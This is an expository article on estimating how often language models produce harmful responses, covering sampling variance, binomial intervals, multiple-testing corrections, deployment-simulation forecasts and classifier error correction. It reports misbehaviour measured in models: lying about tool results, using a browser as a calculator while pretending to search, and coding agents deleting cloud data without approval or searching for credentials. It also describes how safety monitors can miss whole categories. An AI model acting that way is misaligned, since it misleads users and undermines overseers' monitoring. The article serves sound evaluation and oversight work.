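# Estimating How Often a Language Model Causes Harm by Sampling Its Responses to Logged Prompts

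## Estimating a harm rate from sampled responses

The harm rate of a language model is the share of its responses that are harmful in some defined way, such as harassing someone or giving advice on self-harm. Developers estimate it by sampling. They take prompts that people have sent to a deployed model, have the model under study answer them, and count the answers that an automatic check marks as harmful. They can use the result as a forecast of how often a new model will misbehave after release, or as a limit that the model's harm rate must not exceed in training or at release.

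The more traditional practice is to test a model on difficult prompts written or chosen to provoke a failure. Such tests show that a failure is possible but give little idea of how often it will happen in ordinary use, because users seldom send such prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied the sampling approach at OpenAI to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For one model, GPT-5.4, they measured rates in real use from about 4 per 100,000 responses for self-harm to more than 300 per 100,000 for made-up facts. Rates this low cause most of the statistical difficulty, because even a very large sample may contain only a few harmful responses.

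### The quantity to estimate

A policy, written π, is the model viewed as a rule that gives each prompt x a probability distribution over responses y, so the same prompt can get a harmless response one time and a harmful one the next. Logged prompts are prompts, or openings of conversations, that a service recorded in real use and that the evaluator samples. When the log holds a whole conversation, the evaluator keeps only the part up to and including one user message, called the prefix, and has the new model write the next response. Mathematically, the prefix is a long prompt x.

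A harm type k is one defined category of harmful response, such as harassment. Let h_k(x, y) equal 1 if y, as an answer to x, is harmful in that way, and 0 if it is not. The harm rate is the average of this function:

H_k(π) = E[ h_k(x, y) ], where x follows the distribution of logged prompts and y follows π(· | x).

The harm limit τ_k is the highest rate allowed for harm type k, so we require H_k(π) ≤ τ_k. Each type has its own limit because a single limit on the total would let a drop in mild insults offset a rise in help with violence.

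The harm rate describes responses, so counting alarming prompts is a poor way to estimate it. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) compared human severity labels for prompts and their responses. The response was less harmful than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally harmful in 36%, and more harmful in the remaining 3%, which included some benign prompts.

A function that takes only the values 0 and 1 treats a crude insult and a credible threat alike. Hu and colleagues use four levels, from Safe to High. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) also uses a four-level scale, which combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. On that scale, models trained to give the safest useful answer did less serious harm when they failed than older models trained simply to refuse. Severity weights can capture this kind of improvement, which a plain harm rate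 misses. Replacing the 1 in h_k with, for example, 1 for low, 3 for medium and 10 for high severity makes H_k the average severity per response.

But the weights make the estimate noisier. Suppose a sample is expected to contain 20 harmful responses, 15 of low severity, 4 of medium and 1 of high. The plain count has a standard deviation of about 4.5, or 22% of its value. The weighted total is 37 with a standard deviation of 12.3, or 33%, and the one high-severity response accounts for two thirds of the variance. Someone also has to choose the weights, and more sampling can't determine what they should be. Estimating a separate rate for each severity level avoids that choice, but the events counted at each level are even rarer.

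### The instruments and their errors

People can't read 100,000 responses for each of twenty harm types, so evaluators use an automatic instrument in place of h_k. A trained classifier is a model fitted to labelled examples. It scores each response, and the evaluator applies a threshold to the score. An LLM judge is a general language model given written instructions that describe the harm. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking, with one fixed set of instructions per harm type. A rule-based audit is a fixed, programmable check, such as comparing the lookups reported in a response with the log of the tools used. The term "harm classifier" covers both trained classifiers and LLM judges.

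The flag rate is the share of responses that the instrument flags. It differs from the harm rate because every instrument misclassifies some responses. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the instrument flags, specificity is the share of harmless responses that it doesn't flag, and precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines sensitivity and specificity as probabilities given the true label, so neither depends by definition on how common the harm is, whereas precision depends on it heavily.

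When a harm is rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more harmless responses than harmful ones. If the true rate is 20 per 100,000 and the classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, then in 100,000 responses it catches 18 of the 20 harmful ones and wrongly flags about 100 others, for a precision of 15%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to medical screening, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones if the disease affects one person in 10,000.

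The sampling arithmetic is the same for any yes-or-no label, so we start with the simplest case, a perfect instrument that flags every response that causes harm and no others.

### The estimator and its variance

Write p(x) for the probability that the policy answers prompt x harmfully. The harm rate is then the average of p(x) over logged prompts. The Monte Carlo estimator (Monte Carlo meaning estimation by random draws) takes n prompts, samples m responses to each, and divides the number of harmful responses by the total:

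Ĥ_k = (1/nm) Σ_i Σ_j h_k(x_i, y_ij)

On average over repeated samples this equals the true rate. How far a single estimate strays depends on luck in drawing the prompts and luck in drawing the responses. For a given prompt, the average of m responses has mean p(x) and variance p(x)(1 − p(x))/m. The law of total variance adds the spread of those means across prompts, and averaging over n independent prompts divides the sum by n:

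Var(Ĥ_k) = [ Var(p(x)) + E( p(x)(1 − p(x)) )/m ] / n

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same decomposition for benchmark scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first term data noise and the second prediction noise. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the prediction noise.

Suppose the evaluator can afford T responses in total, so that n = T/m. The variance becomes

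[ m·Var(p(x)) + E( p(x)(1 − p(x)) ) ] / T

and m now appears only where it does damage. The best choice is m = 1: one response to each of as many prompts as the budget allows. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different quantity with a variance of the same form. With m = 1 there is a further convenience. The two terms add up to H_k(1 − H_k), whatever the shape of p(x), and the number of harmful responses follows the ordinary binomial distribution.

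Suppose the true rate is 20 per 100,000 and the sample has 100,000 responses, one per prompt. The expected number of harmful responses is 20, with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. Roughly 96% of such samples will contain between 12 and 29 harmful responses. The relative standard error is one over the square root of the expected count, which is 22% here. Reducing it to 10% requires 100 expected harmful responses, and therefore a sample of 500,000.

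How much precision repeated sampling loses depends on how the risk of harm varies across prompts. If every prompt carries the same 0.02% risk, then Var(p(x)) is zero, and ten responses to each of 10,000 prompts estimate the rate as precisely as one response to each of 100,000. If instead one prompt in 1,000 draws a harmful answer 20% of the time and the rest never do, the rate is still 20 per 100,000, but the ten-response design has a standard deviation of 7.5 per 100,000 instead of 4.5. Sampling one response to each of about 36,000 prompts would be just as precise. Real traffic is presumably closer to the second case, since most requests, such as those for recipes and spreadsheet formulas, carry almost no risk.

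Experiments on ordinary benchmarks show the same pattern. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared several ways of dividing a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using calls on new questions first.

The rule of sampling one response per prompt assumes that new prompts are plentiful and free, which is true for a large developer with logs but may not be for an outside auditor. When the set of prompts is fixed, sampling more responses to each one reduces the variance of the estimate. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, a second answer to each question removes a third of the variance, and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds. Sampling one response per prompt also estimates only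 the average of p(x), not its distribution, so it cannot distinguish risk spread evenly across prompts from risk concentrated in a few.

Estimating the harm rate for a particular prompt requires many responses to it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always chose its most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

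Part of that gap comes from the change in how the model chose its words. Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the responses are. A prompt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful answer may never produce one at temperature zero, and the estimate will then be precise but describe a policy that nobody is going to deploy.

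### Responses, conversations and users

A harm rate such as 20 per 100,000 is hard to interpret unless the report says whether it counts responses, conversations or users. These rates can differ by large factors for the same model in the same week, because a conversation or a user counts as affected if even one response is harmful. OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT show how large the difference can be, although they count signs of distress in users rather than harmful responses. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of weekly users.

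Rates can't be converted from one unit to another by a fixed factor. Suppose each user receives 100 responses a week and 20 in every 100,000 responses are harmful. If the harmful responses fall on users at random, about 2% of users receive at least one that week. If the same number all go to one user in a thousand, only 0.1% of users do. The rates here are per response, the natural unit for sampling, but the per-user rate is arguably closer to what the public means when it asks how often a chatbot does harm.

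Concentration of this kind also makes the binomial formula understate the variance. Somebody in a crisis may send thirty messages on the same subject, and a model that answers the first one badly will probably answer the others badly too. If a sample contains b responses from each user, and ρ is the correlation between two responses to the same user, the variance is 1 + (b − 1)ρ times the binomial value. For a rare harm, ρ = 0.1 means that one harmful response raises the chance of harm in another response to the same user to about 10%. With ten responses per user, the factor is then 1.9, and the standard deviation in the running example rises from 4.5 to 6.2.

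The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds up the products of deviations within each cluster instead of assuming that they cancel. Miller applied it to reading-comprehension tests that ask many questions about each passage, and on one of them the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. Several responses to one prompt also form a cluster, so treating them as independent understates the standard error.

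Dependence between responses from the same user is a mild problem for a very large service if the evaluator samples only a small fraction of the traffic. Williams and colleagues draw user turns uniformly from the eligible traffic, and 100,000 turns out of billions will seldom include many from one person. For a small product with a few thousand users, a sample that size would include many turns from the same people. Keeping only one response per user restores independence, but light users then count as much as heavy ones. The result is no longer the harm rate per response unless the evaluator weights each user by how much they use the service.

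### Intervals when the events are few

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful responses in n independent ones is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A sample with no harmful responses therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a claim that the rate is below 3/n. For example, finding none in 100,000 responses supports a claim of "below 3 per 100,000" but not "below 1 per 100,000", since a model with a true rate of 1 per 100,000 would produce no harmful responses in 37% of such samples. The stronger claim requires 300,000 responses with no harmful ones.

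The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, does not work here. With no events, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position*, which argues against normal approximations for small evaluations. They consider the approximation adequate for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but thousands of responses can be too few for rare harms, because the approximation's accuracy depends on the number of events rather than the number of responses.

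Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that one extra observation can sharply reduce how often an interval contains the true rate. When the true rate is 0.5%, the nominal 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 observations and 79.2% of the time with 592. With 592 observations, the interval from a sample with exactly one event ends just below 0.5%, and about 15% of samples have exactly one event.

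Better intervals are easy to compute. The exact interval, due to Clopper and Pearson, contains every rate that the observed count does not rule out at the 2.5% level in either direction. Its true coverage never falls below 95%, and it is often wider than it need be. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a Beta(½, ½) distribution over possible rates, updates it with K harmful responses out of n to Beta(K + ½, n − K + ½), and takes the middle 95%. For a sample of 100,000 responses the three compare as follows, in events per 100,000:

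| Harmful responses found | Normal interval | Exact interval | Jeffreys interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 2.5 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.1 to 4.7 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 9.4 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 1.9 to 11.0 |
| 20 | 11.2 to 28.8 | 12.2 to 30.9 | 12.6 to 30.3 |

(The exact upper end for zero events is 3.7 and not 3 because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, where the 3/n rule puts all 5% on one side.)

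The choice of interval hardly matters by 20 events, but it does below about five, where the standard advice needs some care. Brown and colleagues recommend the Jeffreys interval or the similar Wilson interval for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they prefer the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds a few imaginary successes and failures and then uses the normal formula, because the three are then much alike and it is the simplest. With zero events in 100,000, however, the Agresti–Coull interval extends to 4.6 per 100,000, nearly twice as far as the Jeffreys interval. An evaluator who wants above all to avoid overstating a model's safety has good reason to use the exact interval, even though it is wider than the Jeffreys interval.

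The same Bayesian reasoning also gives a point estimate that is never zero. Williams and colleagues use (K + ½)/(N + 1), the mean of the Jeffreys distribution, where K is the number of harmful responses in a sample of N. If a sample of 100,000 contains none, the forecast is about 0.5 per 100,000. If the forecast were zero, a single harmful response after release would make its error infinite when measured as a ratio.

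### Telling two models apart

Determining whether a new model causes harm more often than the old one takes far more data than estimating either model's rate alone. Suppose the old model has a rate of 10 harmful responses per 100,000 and the new one has a rate of 15, a 50% increase. With 100,000 responses from each, the expected difference is 5 harmful responses, and the standard deviation of that difference is also 5. A two-sided test at the 5% level would detect the increase about 17% of the time.

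For separate samples with one response per prompt, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ H_A(1 − H_A) + H_B(1 − H_B) ] / (H_A − H_B)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% test and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Putting in 10 and 15 per 100,000 gives about 780,000 responses per model. The expected counts are then 78 and 118, far enough apart to stand out from the noise. A doubling, from 10 to 20, needs about 235,000 per model. An increase from 10 to 11 needs more than 16 million, and for most developers that amounts to saying that small changes in rare harms are invisible.

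Giving both models the same prompts somewhat reduces the noise in the estimated difference, because prompts that are risky for one model tend to be risky for the other, and this shared noise cancels. Suppose again that all the harm comes from one prompt in 1,000, to which the old model responds harmfully 10% of the time and the new one 15%. Pairing then cuts the required sample size from 780,000 to about 690,000. The reduction is modest because most of the remaining noise comes from sampling only one response per prompt.

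The one-response rule also matters much less in paired comparisons between models. Wang finds that prediction noise typically exceeds data noise in these comparisons, so averaging several answers to each question helps. In the example just given, ten responses from each model to each of 76,000 shared prompts would detect the difference as reliably as one response to each of 690,000. This requires a tenth more responses in total but only a ninth as many prompts, which is worthwhile when logged prompts are scarce.

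### Many harm types at once

Williams and colleagues track 20 types of misbehaviour. If an evaluator tests each type for an increase at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the tests will produce one false alarm on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A developer who follows up every alarm will spend much of the time investigating random variation, and one who reports only the largest change will usually overstate its size.

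The standard correction uses the union bound, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Testing each of 20 harm types at the 0.25% level therefore keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. The 3/n rule becomes a 6/n rule, so finding no harm of any type in samples of 100,000 responses supports only the joint claim that every rate is below 6 per 100,000. Distinguishing a rate of 10 per 100,000 from one of 15 then requires more data, about 1.5 million responses per model. The bound holds even when harm types overlap, as self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot sometimes do, although the correction is then stricter than necessary.

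Williams and colleagues used the same method for harms that nobody had yet defined. They assumed that at most ten new types of misbehaviour could be present, and that their audit would find any type that occurred at least ten times in the sample. Allowing each type a 0.5% chance of being missed, they calculated that a sample of about 700,000 conversations would be enough to find any new type with a rate above 2.86 per 100,000. At that rate, a type would occur 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in about one sample in 200. The guarantee depends on the assumption about the audit, and their only evidence for it is that the audit would have caught one fairly common behaviour in an earlier model.

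Whether a correction for multiple tests is needed depends on the claim. A statement that all 20 rates lie below their upper bounds needs one, and so does a search for whichever harm type got worse. A release rule that requires the model to pass a separate 5% test for every type doesn't need one to protect against releasing a bad model. A model that exceeds one of its limits will pass the test for that limit at most 5% of the time, however many other tests there are. Testing many harm types does make this rule more likely to reject an acceptable model, which has 20 chances to fail by bad luck.

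## The case for counting flags on replayed conversations

The simplest way to use a flag rate is without correcting for the classifier's errors. The evaluator replays old conversations with the new model, counts the responses that the classifier flags, and predicts that the same classifier will flag the same share of responses after release. A few weeks later, anyone with access to the logs can check the prediction. Most safety tests can't be checked this way. Williams and colleagues call this method deployment simulation. In a short version of their study for an online forum, they argue that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses".

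### The five steps

The evaluator first draws prefixes uniformly at random from a deployed model's recent traffic. Ordinary and alarming requests therefore appear in their real proportions, so the flag rate needs no reweighting, and nobody has to guess in advance which prompts will cause trouble. However, Williams and colleagues included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded Temporary Chats, enterprise accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files.

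In the second step, the candidate model awaiting release writes a single response to each prefix in an environment that resembles the real product as closely as possible. The earlier replies in the prefix come from the old model, so the simulation can miss harm that builds up as a user and the new model react to each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

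Third, an automated audit searches the simulated responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Fourth, the evaluator adds any new kinds to the list, freezes one measurement procedure for each kind, and computes the flag rates. In this study the procedure was an LLM judge that labelled only the last response in each conversation. The flag rates are the forecasts, and they are ready in time to affect the release decision.

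In the fifth step, after release, the evaluator runs the same judges on real conversations with the new model and checks whether the list lacked any important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close each forecast was to the observed rate.

A new harm type needs new instructions for the judge but no new prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) argues that better coverage then depends on computing power instead of on writing more tests. Real conversations also look much less like tests to the model than invented ones do.

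### What a correct forecast proves

If the developer changed the judge between the two measurements, a higher flag rate after release could come from the model or from the judge. Keeping the judge fixed rules out a change in the judge as the cause. It also means the forecast can still be accurate when the judge makes mistakes. In the earlier example of a harm that occurs in 20 of 100,000 responses, the judge flags 118 responses in the simulation, about 100 of them wrongly. If it makes the same errors on real conversations, it flags 118 there too, and the forecast of the flag count is exactly right.

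A judge that flagged one response in a thousand at random would also produce very accurate forecasts. So although a correct forecast is good evidence that the replayed conversations resemble the real ones, it is no evidence that the judge can recognise harm. For evidence that the judges can, Williams and colleagues rely on OpenAI's earlier validation of them for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. They accept that the judges may be imperfect.

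The best defence of uncorrected flags is that a release decision often depends on whether the new model is worse than the old one. If the judge is better than chance and has the same error rates for both models, the flag rate rises whenever the harm rate does. The size of the rise is less informative. In the example, doubling the harm rate to 40 per 100,000 raises the flag rate by only 15%, from 118 to 136 per 100,000.

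### Forecasting the direction of change

The 1.3 million conversations in the study date from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 are with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of the 20 types that Williams and colleagues tracked are forms of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, and simulated the releases of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

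They compared the simulation with a test that OpenAI already used in its system cards, a set of difficult prompts taken from real use because earlier models had answered them badly. This test covers nine types of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the realised flag rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Across all 20 types of disallowed content, the simulation was right about the direction of 84% of changes this large.

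The gap between 12 and 7 comes from two types. The methods gave different predictions for extremism in all three releases and for help with violent wrongdoing in two, and the simulation was right all five times. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to any difficult prompt about extremism, so the difficult-prompt test predicted no change and was counted as wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 and the difficult-prompt test on 7 of 10. The simulation also had little evidence on extremism. For GPT-5.4 it predicted a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, or from about one flag to two in a sample of 200,000.

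For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts were right in 9. Neither is much better than chance, though many changes that small may be noise.

Before release, a developer doesn't know which rates will change a lot, so it is more useful to know how often a large forecast change comes true. The study's published rates are rounded, but they allow a rough answer. The simulation forecast that the rate would change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases. The rate moved in the forecast direction in 10 of those 12, and by a factor of at least 1.5 in 7. The two forecasts with the wrong direction were both for GPT-5.2. In one, the simulation predicted that the rate of help with violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half, but it rose by a quarter.

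### Forecasting the rate itself

The table shows flag rates per 100,000 responses for nine of the 20 types. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

| Type | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
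| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The strongest evidence for the method is its forecast for lying about tools. The flag rate more than tripled between the two models, and the forecast came within 5% of the new rate. The forecast for emotional reliance was a third of the actual rate. The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times more common than forecast, apparently because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

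Across all 60 forecasts (20 types for each of three releases), the correlation between forecast and realised rates was 0.91 on a log scale, where a rise from 10 to 20 is the same size as a rise from 100 to 200. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5. Both figures are less impressive than they sound, because some types are more than 100 times as common as others and a type that is common in one model is usually common in the next, so even a forecast of no change does well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a log-scale correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

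The simulation is more useful when the rate changes substantially. It came closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a bias in their simulation, which matters most when the old rate is already nearly right. The old rates have a worse defect for anyone deciding on a release, because a forecast that assumes no change can never predict that the new model will be worse.

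### The preregistered tests

Williams and colleagues preregistered their main comparisons, which means that they put the forecasts and the planned analysis on public record before seeing the outcomes. They scored each forecast p by the binomial negative log-likelihood per response:

L(p) = −[ K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p) ] / N

Here N is the number of responses sampled after release and K is the number that the judge flagged. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on p, NL(p) is the negative log probability that the forecast gave to the observed count. A lower score is better, and a forecaster minimises the expected score by stating the true rate.

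For small rates, the score of a forecast p minus that of a rival forecast q is approximately

θ log(q/p) + p − q

where θ = K/N is the realised rate. Multiplying all three rates by ten multiplies the difference by ten, so common types count for far more than rare ones. For fabricated facts, θ is 0.00322, the simulation's p is 0.00127 and the old rate q is 0.00268, which makes the simulation worse by about 0.0010. For extremism the simulation was closer than the old rate, but this improved its score by only 0.000014, about a seventieth as much.

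The first hypothesis was that the simulation would score better than the previous model's rates on average over the 20 types. It scored slightly worse. The team used a sign-flip test to see how easily chance could produce such an average. If the two sets of forecasts were equally good, the difference for each type would be just as likely to have the opposite sign. The team therefore calculated the average for all 2²⁰ combinations of signs. The p-value is the share of these averages that favour the simulation at least as much as the observed one. It was 0.66, which does not support the hypothesis.

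Three types determined this result. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking worsened the simulation's average result by 0.0010 and 0.0006, and lying about tools improved it by 0.0010. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average. The test provides little information about rare harms such as extremism and self-harm, because their differences are too small to affect the average.

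The second hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast flag rates more accurately than the difficult prompts. The difficult prompts do not give a rate directly, so for each type the team used the three earlier models to fit a straight line relating the logarithm of the unsafe share on the prompts to the logarithm of the real flag rate, then used that line to forecast the rate for GPT-5.4. A forecast from a line through three points is fragile. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, the line gave 0.7 per 100,000, but the realised rate was 11.4. The simulation was more accurate on 6 of the 9 types (p = 0.047).

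That result looks significant, but Williams and colleagues state that it is not confirmatory, because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes. The conclusions changed with each version:

| Version | Wins against old rates | p | Wins against difficult prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after improving the simulation | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
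| Final, after correcting errors | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The team filed the April forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but a day before any member looked at the outcomes, which covered days 7 to 21 after release. The team then found two mistakes. One had weakened the forecasts from difficult prompts. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were. Correcting the mistakes made the simulation compare less favorably with both the difficult prompts and the old rates, and the team reported the corrected figures as its results.

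The April forecasts are a fair test of the improved method, since nobody could have tuned them to the outcomes. But anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 could have used only the March forecasts, and neither test was statistically significant at the usual 5% level with those.

### Detecting new kinds of misbehaviour

The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in GPT-5.4's real traffic at or above the detection threshold given earlier, 2.86 per 100,000 for a sample of about 700,000 conversations. For N conversations, the threshold θ* is the lowest rate that satisfies

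P( Binomial(N, θ*) < 10 ) ≤ 0.05/10

The right-hand side is the 0.5% chance of a miss that the team allowed for each type. When events are rare, the binomial count nearly follows a Poisson distribution with mean Nθ*, and a Poisson count with mean 20.0 has a 0.5% chance of falling below ten. The threshold is therefore 20.0/N, which would be 10 per 100,000 with 200,000 conversations. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new type.

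The assumption that the audit has perfect recall for types occurring at least ten times is, in one respect, weaker than it seems, because the audit can miss most occurrences of a type and still detect the type. Suppose it notices each occurrence independently with probability s, and that noticing one is enough. It then misses a type at the threshold rate with probability e^(−20s), which is 0.5% when s is about 0.26.

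Misses are unlikely to be independent. An audit that does not treat some behaviour as wrong will overlook every instance of it. A large sample can make up for misses spread evenly over categories, but if they are concentrated in a few categories, those categories stay hidden. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a relevant experiment on a different tool, a monitor for coding agents that rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI took examples from a known category and removed that category, or nearly all the detail about it, from the monitor's instructions. The altered monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 examples at 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half at 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed most of these examples.

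### Later forecasts

OpenAI has continued to publish simulated rates, but its later system cards show that a forecast can easily become impossible to check. In April 2026, OpenAI estimated that its judge would flag about 56 in 100,000 GPT-5.5 responses for harassment, and called the method experimental and sometimes significantly biased. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave a harassment forecast of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family.

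Most of that drop must come from the measurement. When OpenAI simulated both models with the new procedure, the only significant changes in disallowed content were a 40% rise in sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in bad responses on mental health. A sixfold fall in harassment would very likely have shown up too. OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair validation of the GPT-5.5 forecasts infeasible, and it promised to make validation a priority for future cards. To keep a forecast checkable, the developer therefore has to preserve the whole procedure, including the judge, until the outcomes are known.

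OpenAI has roughly compared the simulation with real use for its internal coding agents. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, monitoring of internal use then showed increases "of similar magnitude". This supports the predicted direction and approximate size of the change in one kind of traffic, but it doesn't test a separate rate for each type of harm.

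OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the same method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued every task from the same point, and the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 of Sol's. If the two counts are independent, the difference of 39 has a standard error of about 10, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, flags for searching for credentials were more frequent for Astra. Both counts come from simulations, and testing the predicted halving would require the same monitor's flag rates from real use of both models.

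## The case for correcting the counts with human labels

A flag rate can predict later flag rates accurately and still be a poor estimate of how often a model causes harm. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive on a medical screening test is "a bad estimate" of how common the disease is, and worked out how to adjust it. Lee and colleagues recommend the same adjustment for LLM judges. People label some of the responses, and the evaluator uses those labels to measure the judge's errors and then correct the count for them with a formula.

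### From flag rate to harm rate

Write F for the flag rate, H for the harm rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Correct flags make up Se × H of all responses, and false flags make up (1 − Sp) × (1 − H), so

F = Se × H + (1 − Sp) × (1 − H)

Collecting the terms in H gives F = (1 − Sp) + J × H, where J = Se + Sp − 1 is Youden's J. A model that never did harm would still have a flag rate of 1 − Sp, and each additional harmful response adds J flags on average. Solving for H gives

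H = (F + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The Rogan–Gladen estimator is this formula with measured values in place of the true ones. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) points out that the estimator fails when J is zero. The classifier then flags harmful and harmless responses equally often, so the flag rate contains no information about harm.

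Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.9995, and the true harm rate is 20 per 100,000. In 100,000 responses, the classifier flags 16 of the 20 harmful ones and about 50 of the 99,980 harmless ones. Only 24% of these 66 flags are correct, and the flag rate is more than three times the harm rate. If the harm rate exceeds about 250 per 100,000, the same classifier produces more misses than false flags, so the flag rate is lower than the harm rate.

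With the correct error rates, the formula recovers the true rate, since 66 minus 50, divided by 0.7995, is 20. But the result depends heavily on the fourth decimal place of the specificity. If the evaluator uses a specificity of 0.9994, the corrected estimate is 7.5 per 100,000, and if the evaluator uses 0.9996, it is 32.5. At 0.9993 it is −5, which is impossible. Sensitivity matters much less. Using 0.70 or 0.90 instead of 0.80 changes the estimate only to 23 or 18, because sensitivity just rescales the 16 flags that remain after the subtraction.

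*Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) gives the same warning about tests for rare diseases. A well-known case is a 2020 survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, in which 1.5% of the sample tested positive. The Stanford team that ran it put the infection rate between 0.7% and 1.8%. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) widens the interval to between 0.3% and 2.4%, mostly because it lets the test's error rates vary between laboratories. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* uses a specificity of 99.5%, with an interval from 98.8% to 99.8%. At 98.8%, false positives would account for about four fifths of the survey's positive tests.

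### How many labels the correction needs

Evaluators measure the error rates on a calibration set, which consists of responses that both people and the classifier have labelled. If it contains m₀ harmless responses, the standard error of the estimated specificity is √(Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀). Reducing this to 0.0001, the change in specificity that moved the estimate from 20 to 7.5, takes about 50,000 harmless responses. The classifier will falsely flag only about 25 of them, and the specificity estimate depends on that small count.

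The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend includes this uncertainty as well as the uncertainty in the flag rate. It rests on the variance

Var(Ĥ) = [ F(1 − F)/n + (1 − H)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + H² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²

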